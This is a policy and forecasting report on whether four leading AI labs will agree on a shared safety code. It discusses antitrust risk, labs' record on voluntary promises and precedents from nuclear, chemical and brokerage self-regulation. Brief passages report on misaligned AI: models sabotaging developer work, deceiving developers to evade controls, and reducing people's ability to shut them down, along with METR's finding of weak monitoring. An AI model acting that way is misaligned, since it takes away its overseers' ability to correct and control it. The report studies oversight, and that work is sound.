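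The suit didn't stop the labs from cooperating. Eleven days after the consumers filed it, all four defendants signed the White House accord. The accord carries little legal risk because its promises are mostly separate, which is also one reason it fails the strict reading. A strict code would require the labs to make promises to each other, and those would give a plaintiff proof of an agreement. But if the labs promised only to secure their models' weights, keep records of internal use and report escapes, that proof wouldn't help the plaintiff much.

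### Standards that shut out competitors

A code can also harm competition by putting too heavy a burden on companies that had no part in writing it. The leading case is *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association published a model electrical code that many American governments adopted as law. When the association considered approving plastic tubing for electrical wires, which would compete with steel, steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote against it at the annual meeting. The proposal lost 394 to 390. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million in damages, before tripling.

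The steel company Allied Tube argued that its real aim was to influence governments, which companies may do together without violating antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body whose voters had a financial interest in the outcome. But the Court also recognised that private safety standards can benefit competition, as long as they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure stops members with a stake in the result from biasing it.

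This matters for SAFA because its first members may not include Meta or most developers of open models. Suppose its founders voted to require that developers be able to switch off every copy of a model. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers could comply, but one that publishes the weights couldn't. SAFA would have a good defence if independent experts had concluded that only this rule would contain a particular danger, but the open developers would have a much better case if the founders had overruled experts who recommended a less restrictive rule. The founders' hope that Congress would later turn the standard into law wouldn't help them.

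Some officials already suspect the labs of wanting to shut out competitors. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), advised everyone to be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name a company. The Trump administration later called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

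There is good historical reason for the suspicion. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to a long record of industries setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them as safety measures. AI labs could set such standards even if they were sincere, because people who believe their own methods are the safest will tend to write standards that those methods meet.

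SAFA could reduce the risk by letting smaller developers vote, basing its rules on what a model can do rather than how the developer sells it, and letting rejected companies appeal. These measures would probably make its standards take longer to write and weaken some of them.

### Existing protections

The labs have several ways to lower their legal risk, though none of them fully protects a joint pause.

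The **Standards Development Organization Advancement Act** of 2004 requires courts to judge a standards body's work on standards by the rule of reason. A body that notifies the government within 90 days of starting the work has to pay only actual damages if it loses a lawsuit, which would reduce the $720 million in the earlier example to $240 million. But the Act doesn't protect the companies that belong to the body, so a plaintiff could still seek triple damages from Google or OpenAI. To qualify, a body also needs open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. SAFA might not meet these conditions if three large labs made all its decisions.

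In a **business review letter**, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan. A favourable letter about a common test would be quite reassuring, and several of the Chamber's experts recommend seeking one. But the department can change its mind, and the letter doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs such as the four consumers. Just Security says that getting a letter often takes months, which is too slow if a lab has just discovered that its model can escape.

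**Petitioning the government** is generally immune from antitrust law, even when companies ask for a rule that would hurt their competitors. The labs could therefore lobby Congress together for a compulsory pause. The immunity wouldn't cover a private agreement to pause until Congress acted.

**Government action** gives the strongest protection, because a lab that pauses because the law requires it isn't relying on an agreement with anybody. Encouragement from officials doesn't give the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had tacitly approved their scheme. So the White House gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic no legal protection when it told them to settle standards among themselves. Promises to a government can even lead to an investigation. In 2019 the Justice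 Department investigated four carmakers that had accepted stricter emissions limits in a deal with California, though it dropped the matter a few months later.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. To use this option, the administration would have to take responsibility for the labs' agreement, which seems unlikely while it is accusing them of trying to shut out competitors.

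Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without publishing a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about this when the agencies later asked for comments on new guidance. It was one of several organisations that asked them to cover AI safety. The agencies had issued nothing on the subject by August 2026, and the Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance in November.

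### The proposed exemption

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that share information and help each other deal with certain AI risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks, if the companies first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were worried about and what they planned to restrict.

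The risks the bill covers include AI that substantially reduces people's ability to control it or shut it down, and AI that improves itself in a way that could have this result. Few other American legal texts cover these main elements of a takeover.

The exemption has strict conditions. A company that relied on it would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. This could be difficult. If a lab short of chips saved a lot of money during a pause, a plaintiff would argue that the saving was the real reason for the pause. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall risk, perhaps by giving Chinese labs time to catch up. The part on sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts, and refusing to supply outsiders would probably remain unprotected.

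If the bill became law, it would make a strict yes more likely for two reasons. A joint pause would be legally safer, and labs that wanted the exemption would need evidence of their purpose, which would give even sceptical ones a good reason to write "loss of control" into the code.

The bill is modelled on a cybersecurity law. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC assured companies that antitrust law shouldn't stop them from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies were still uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption. If the agencies published similar guidance on AI in January 2027 and Congress again took 20 months, the exemption would arrive in September 2028, too late for the 2027 deadline. Such laws can also expire, as the 2015 law was close to doing in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

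Congress could enact the exemption faster by attaching it to a bill it has to pass anyway. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. The separate bill has supporters from both parties, but the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) lists no action on the Senate version since its introduction.

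Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption. Some worried that Congress would write a rigid rule that new technology would soon make obsolete, and preferred guidance because the agencies could revise it. One of them raised the problem from the engineers' case, that the agencies would be balancing safety against competition without the authority or expertise to do so. That seems a better argument for involving Congress than for relying on guidance, since the Supreme Court left that balancing to Congress.

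The administration may be more open to some parts of the exemption than others. In April 2026 it promised to help companies coordinate against Chinese copying of American models, whereas its complaint about moats concerned a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. An exemption for sharing information therefore looks more achievable than one for a pause.

### Is antitrust an excuse?

Some critics think the labs exaggerate the antitrust problem. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* is less hostile but argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Miller is an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, so a lab might get similar advice.

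The labs' actions support Miller. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, six companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, and three labs are planning SAFA without an antitrust exemption. The labs don't need an exemption to make the low-risk promises that would satisfy the strict reading, so antitrust law will be a poor explanation if they fail to make those promises.

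The fear is real, though. The best evidence is a case where the labs had a commercial reason to cooperate. They all lose money when Chinese companies copy their models, and each lab sees only part of the copying. Yet the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that because of antitrust concerns, its members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect the copying and hadn't discussed how to stop it. The Forum would benefit from an exemption, so it had an incentive to emphasise the problem. But if the labs only used antitrust as an excuse to avoid expensive safety work, they would have had no reason to avoid these discussions.

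A Just Security article by two contributors who advised the bill's sponsors describes how fear of antitrust law can discourage cooperation. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may need to warn someone at another lab quickly. The company's lawyers can't give blanket approval for such contacts, because their legality depends on the facts of each case, and a busy researcher may not bother to ask. The article acknowledges that rivalry between the companies also limits cooperation.

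An antitrust exemption would show how much of the labs' reluctance to coordinate comes from legal risk. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, in a statement released by Senator Banks's office (2026), expects that labs would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if they could coordinate without that risk. They also could no longer cite antitrust law as a reason for not agreeing on a pause.

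## Do labs keep voluntary safety promises?

AI labs have mostly kept safety promises that were easy to keep or easy for outsiders to check. They have kept others late, and have rewritten some of the most demanding ones before they had to act on them. In other industries, voluntary codes have worked better when somebody inspected the companies and could penalize them for bad results. The AI labs have begun to accept inspection, but so far their agreements contain no penalties.

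### Scores on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had accepted the 2023 White House commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company paid outsiders for finding flaws in its AI systems. A company got a point only if it had published the evidence itself, so leaks and news reports didn't count. Two researchers independently answered every question about each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (about 76%), and the full team of four settled the rest.

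Companies scored an average of 53.3% for keeping their voluntary commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Meta 66.7%, so all the clearly leading labs that had signed the commitments scored above average. xAI had not signed them.

Companies did well on promises that suited their business. All 16 had described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits what they report about individual companies.

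The commitments related to takeover mainly through a list of risk areas to test, which included whether a model could copy itself. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing every area on the list. Google and Meta may have done the same tests privately, but outsiders could not tell.

That is also the study's main limitation. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything, and a detailed account of its security might help thieves. A point also proves little, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company was also doing things that undermined them, and they couldn't tell what it would have done without the commitments.

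Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74.4% on average, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. Membership may not explain the gap, because the Forum's members are also among the largest developers, with more staff and more to publish, and might have scored just as well without it. If joining an industry body does make labs keep their promises, that would be encouraging for SAFA.

### Late frameworks and late test results

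In the Seoul commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks before they signed, and Meta published one a week before the summit. xAI published a draft on the opening day, but it applied only to models that xAI wasn't yet developing. xAI promised a final version within three months. In May, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed this deadline too. xAI published the final version in August, about six weeks after it released Grok 4, the model with the largest known training run.

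Labs have also been late with test results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety information about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety report in August.

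Test results published even a few weeks after a release can't help outsiders judge beforehand whether it is safe. Neither Google nor OpenAI admitted to breaking a promise. Their defenses relied on the definitions of "release" and "frontier model", which a shared code would need to spell out.

A precise promise isn't enough if nobody outside the lab can check it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down requests for computing power from the team doing this research and had never given it close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Only insiders could have known whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because it had never published how much computing power it had.

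### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a new level of ability before it had prepared the right safeguards. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. This is the most informative case about whether a shared code would last, because Anthropic made safety its main reason for existing and explained its decision in detail.

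The promise had some good effects. When it announced its new policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the old one with making it develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using these filters under the old policy in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's.

Anthropic also loosened several smaller rules. Its record of changes to the policy shows that in October 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It considered the lapses harmless, and the new version of the policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three. In May 2025, the month its stricter security standard first came into use, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated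 insiders.

Anthropic also widened the exceptions to the pause. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. By 2026, this exception had more or less become the standard policy.

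One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Another reason was that governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth, although Anthropic had hoped they would act as the dangers became clearer.

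The third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the policy's later requirements. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that the highest level of security for model weights isn't currently possible, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic decided against defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, because it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

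Competition underlies these reasons. Anthropic argues that if one lab pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the lab that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor reports that an executive made the same point to TIME, and quotes a board member who was glad that Anthropic was no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The argument about competition is reasonable, and it also makes a shared code attractive. But Anthropic acknowledged in its new policy that the situation it described had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because keeping it might one day be too burdensome, even though a binding promise is supposed to hold when a lab is tempted to break it.

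The new policy still contains the conditional promises to delay dangerous models. It also calls for risk reports every three to six months and lists safety goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on. In it, Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, which any company can do.

### The critics

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some decided that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else would make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. The policy always allowed for amendments, so strictly speaking Anthropic changed its promise rather than breaking it, but this makes little difference to a competitor who was relying on the promise.

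Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained instead that Anthropic's policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that AI does now. She thinks the company was merely dropping a "veneer of safety". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle, in which weaker commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives labs more reason to weaken their commitments.

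The Center for AI Safety went much further in November. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the accompanying announcement mentions the dropped commitment to pause. The announcement also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

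*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including Nobel laureates, several AI safety researchers and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The coalition is impressively broad, but that makes the statement harder to interpret. Somebody who wants faster AI presumably doesn't mind that Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and may have signed because of Anthropic's lobbying for regulation. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is also unfair to the February change, because Anthropic published a long explanation the same day.

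On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily after all. It is delaying its next training run from November to January and moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

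So a lab may hold back without having promised to. But a delay it never promised is less useful to other labs than a promise, because they can't plan around it or check it. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, so outsiders have only the company's word that training would otherwise have begun in November.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its safeguards depend on what other labs do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

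Meta's earlier framework had a similar effect, though less obviously. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released a model that enabled the same catastrophe, Meta's model might not reach that level, however dangerous it was.

Each clause makes sense on its own, because a safeguard that blocks instructions for a weapon does less good if everyone can get the instructions from another company. But if every lab has such a clause, one careless lab can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance of lowering its safeguards in a given year for its own reasons. The chance that at least one does so is 41%, so if the rest then follow, each lab's chance of ending up with weaker safeguards that year rises from 10% to 41%. OpenAI's requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the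 careless lab limits the damage, but weak safeguards would meet that requirement if the careless lab had none.

Conditional promises can also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. A shared code could set a minimum standard that every signatory must meet, whatever its competitors do, and leave labs free to copy each other's stronger safeguards.

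### What outside reviewers could see

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its Summer 2026 index. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators. The institute had collected this evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs and Meta with a D+. xAI got an F and was the only one of these five that hadn't answered the survey. None of the five got more than a D+ for their plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

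The reviewers could compare what companies had published and see where a policy was vague. They couldn't check inside a lab whether staff followed the policy, and the companies supplied the survey answers. The grades also depend on how strict the reviewers were and how they weighted the evidence. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. The institute's founder and its president both signed the November statement against Anthropic, so Anthropic's first place doesn't seem to be a favour. The ranking also doesn't contradict the statement, because the best of nine companies could still be unsafe.

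METR has had much better access. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This was an important precedent because four leading labs let the same outsiders examine the same kind of risk at the same time. METR also said that, apart from what it noted in the report, the companies hadn't made it leave out anything important to its conclusions.

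Anthropic has gone further than the others. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require outside review for models at this level.

In October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

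METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made it think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Most graders and journalists read only the published report, which would have given them too favourable a view. Access therefore matters a great deal, but METR's access still couldn't settle whether the models had dangerous aims, because the science for that doesn't exist yet. It is much easier for an external auditor to find out whether a lab did what it promised than whether that was enough.

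### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

The most encouraging precedent comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

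INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what good work looks like and where people hide problems. After about two weeks, INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it reveals them to the chief executives at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the other chief executives.

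A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the nuclear companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that takes INPO's grades into account when it sets prices. The insurer also requires plants to belong to INPO, so a company that left could lose its insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backs up both. Embarrassment alone was not enough at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management for years without much effect. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a damning letter about its management, and the company's two most senior executives left within months.

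American reactors became much more reliable in these years. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. In 2002, however, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of steel. The damage had grown for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it on their visits.

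### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to accept it. It covered matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. But in the code's early years, members reported on their own progress, no outsider had to check their reports, and the association didn't expel companies for ignoring the code.

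*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, worked. The study used government data from 1987 to 1996 on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. It weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than companies that hadn't joined.

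This doesn't prove that the code made members worse, because dirtier companies were more likely to be members and may have found it harder to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. One possible explanation is that members benefited from a good reputation whether or not they followed the code. The association later required members to get outside certification.

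### Stockbrokers: rules with the government behind them

Demis Hassabis wanted to model an AI standards body on FINRA, which gets its power from federal law. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to set up a self-regulatory organisation, and since 1983 almost all brokers who deal with the public have had to join one. FINRA can therefore demand documents and testimony from its members, and ban those who refuse.

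Government supervision also limits FINRA. The SEC must approve most of its rules and can change them, and a broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. This supervision also gives FINRA some protection from antitrust law, because courts are reluctant to punish conduct that Congress has put under the SEC's control. SAFA would have no such protection unless Congress provided it.

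Federal backing doesn't guarantee that a self-regulator will be tough on its members. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, which made money for the dealers. FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police the dealers, hadn't stopped it. In 1996 the SEC censured the regulator and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. Outsiders discovered the problem because the prices were public, whereas most of the equivalent evidence about AI labs, such as records of how they use their models internally, is private.

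### Which conditions do the AI labs have?

The table compares the three precedents with the AI labs in December 2026.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | FINRA | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's disaster hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| Outsiders inspect members | Yes, including staff of other plants | No | Yes | Promised by six companies, with some early examples |
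| A bad result costs money | Higher premiums | No | Fines and bans | Not under their own agreements |
| A regulator can step in | Yes | Yes, but it didn't enforce the code | Yes | Partly, in California and Europe |
| Leaving is costly | Loss of insurance | Loss of reputation | Loss of the right to trade | Loss of reputation |

Three cases can't show exactly which condition made the difference. But Responsible Care is informative, because it came from the same kind of fear as INPO, had a detailed text and covered a whole trade association, yet lacked inspection and penalties. Signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors, but the accord has no penalties, so for now it is closer to Responsible Care with auditors than to INPO. SAFA would also lack penalties unless insurers or the government start to require membership.

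AI labs also face some difficulties that the nuclear companies didn't. Most American electricity companies were local monopolies in the 1980s, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor. AI labs compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers look around for two weeks, which is one reason to use independent auditors. Reactors are also hard to hide, whereas training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Anthropic argued in June, according to Quartz (2026). Finally, INPO's inspectors knew roughly what a safe plant looked like, but nobody yet knows what a safe version of a very capable AI model looks like.

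### What California's law adds

California law may already provide part of the missing penalty for breaking safety promises. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect model weights and manage the dangers of using their own models internally.

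The law also requires companies to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, which would rule out delays like those of 2025 for models above the threshold. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Such incidents include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

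*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind California's law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the state the power to check what they say. New York and Illinois have used similar frameworks. But California still has to build up the people and methods to check companies' claims, and the report describes the law as only a first step.

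SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into something close to a legal duty. If a lab's framework says it will test every model for sabotage before internal use, and the lab skips the test, it may be breaking the law. However, a lab can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. It may even encourage labs to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

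The fines are also small. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter a lab that could earn $100 million by releasing a model a month early. A public finding that the lab had broken its own safety rules could cost it more, through lawsuits and lost customers. The law may not last, either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that even Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill would have overridden a lot of state law.

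Still, the labs could use SB 53 to strengthen a shared code without waiting for Congress. If four labs copied the code into their published frameworks, California could enforce it against each one that met the law's thresholds. The labs would also need to address their freedom to amend those frameworks, for example by committing in each one to give the others six months' notice before weakening any shared rule. A lab that weakened a rule without notice would be violating its own framework, and the attorney general might be able to act on that.

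## How likely is a shared code by 2027, 2035 and 2045?

On the strict reading, there is perhaps a 15% chance that four leading labs will agree on a shared safety code by the end of 2027, rising to a little over 40% by 2035 and about 50% by 2045. On the loose reading, they have very probably agreed on one already. The strict figures come from a rough model, because no published forecast covers the same question.

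### What forecasters have predicted

Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a community forecast, and three of its questions come fairly close.

One Metaculus question, opened in May 2023, was whether three or more frontier labs would issue a joint statement before 2026 committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. By mid-November 2025, 58 people had made forecasts and the community forecast was 10%, with the middle half of the forecasts between 5% and about 17%. The forecasters evidently didn't think the conditional promise to stop in the Seoul commitments counted as such a statement. Even 10% looks high with only seven weeks left, and some of the 58 had probably not updated their forecasts for months. No such statement seems to have appeared in those seven weeks, so the answer was presumably no.

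As of mid-November 2025, 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that one of these labs would pause all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. None of them seems to have done so, which suggests the question resolved no. But a low forecast for one year can be a poor guide to the next. Eleven months after the deadline, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks to work on safety, which is close to what the question described.

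The third question, Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate*, is whether each frontier lab will be working with at least one other on alignment or safety research on 1 January 2030. The forecast fell from 16% in November 2025 to 11% in June 2026, when 51 people had taken part. The question has no outcome yet, and the June forecast came before the White House accord and the plans for SAFA.

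None of these forecasts can substitute for a forecast of a shared code, which is missing. Three labs could promise in one sentence to constrain capabilities without adopting a code, and four labs could adopt a strict code on security and incident reports that didn't constrain capabilities. One lab could pause without any agreement. Labs could do joint research without shared rules, and the question about joint research requires every frontier lab to take part, so it would resolve to "no" if one lab stayed out, even if all the others had signed a code.

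### A question about judges or about events

On the loose reading, the labs don't have to do anything more, because enough of them have signed the EU code and the White House accord. The remaining doubt is whether a judge would accept either text, and waiting won't do much to resolve it. The chance of a yes also can't fall from one date to the next, because labs that abandon an agreement will still have made it.

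Under the strict reading, by contrast, everybody can agree that the answer so far is no. It will become yes only if particular people take steps such as drafting rules, persuading a fourth lab and signing, so a forecaster needs to estimate how likely they are to do so.

### Turning a yearly chance into a forecast

Suppose the labs have the same chance, r, of reaching a strict agreement in every year that they haven't yet reached one. The chance that they fail for n years in a row is (1 − r)^n, so the chance that they succeed at least once is:

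chance of a code = 1 − (1 − r)^n

From the start of 2027, there are 8 years until the start of 2035 and 18 until the start of 2045.

| Yearly chance | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 42% |
| 10% | 57% | 85% |

The labs have gone almost three and a half years since the first White House commitments without a strict agreement, but this hardly helps to choose between the rows. If the chance of a strict agreement had been 10% a year, the chance of going that long without one would have been about 70%. At 3% a year, it would have been about 90%.

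Nobody knows the rate. If 3% and 10% are equally likely, the chance of a code is the average of the two rows, or 39% by 2035 and 64% by 2045. If there is still no code in 2035, the probability that the true rate is 10% drops from 50% to about 35%. Each year without an agreement should therefore make a forecaster a little more pessimistic about the next, whereas a steady rate assumes the same chance every year.

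A steady rate is also unrealistic because opportunities come in bunches. A few years like 2026 could matter more than a decade of quiet ones. Within eight weeks that autumn, after a summer of hacking incidents, three labs confirmed their plans for a standards body, six companies signed the accord and several signed the Paris Call.

The biggest flaw in the calculation is that it assumes the labs can keep trying until 2045, when something might end their chances sooner. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of a code and a 10% chance of an event that rules one out for good. The chance of a code is then 42% by 2035 instead of 57%, and 49% by 2045 instead of 85%. The last ten years add only 7 percentage points in this example, because by 2035 a code has usually been either agreed or ruled out.

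### What would change the odds

A **serious incident** would probably raise the odds of a code more than anything else, if it frightened the labs without leading the government to take over. The nuclear industry founded its inspection body within a year of Three Mile Island. The attack on Hugging Face did much less damage, but politicians reacted quickly. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a letter in which seven Democrats and three Republicans called the recent incidents "warning shots" and asked the House to pass AI legislation urgently. Such reactions also limit how much an incident can raise the odds of a code, because the worse the incident, the less willing Congress will be to let the labs write their own rules.

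SAFA's launch would be the most useful single piece of news, but a shared code would also require several later steps. SAFA's founders hoped to start by early 2027. There is perhaps a 75% chance that they launch early enough to matter that year, a 50% chance that they then recruit a fourth leading lab by December, a 40% chance that they make specific measures a condition of membership by then, and a 75% chance that the rules name loss of control. Multiplying these gives 11%. Other routes, such as an annex to the White House accord, might add 4 points, which brings the estimate for the end of 2027 to 15%. That estimate should roughly double if SAFA launches in January with Microsoft as a full member and a draft rulebook, and fall below 10% if SAFA hasn't launched by the summer.

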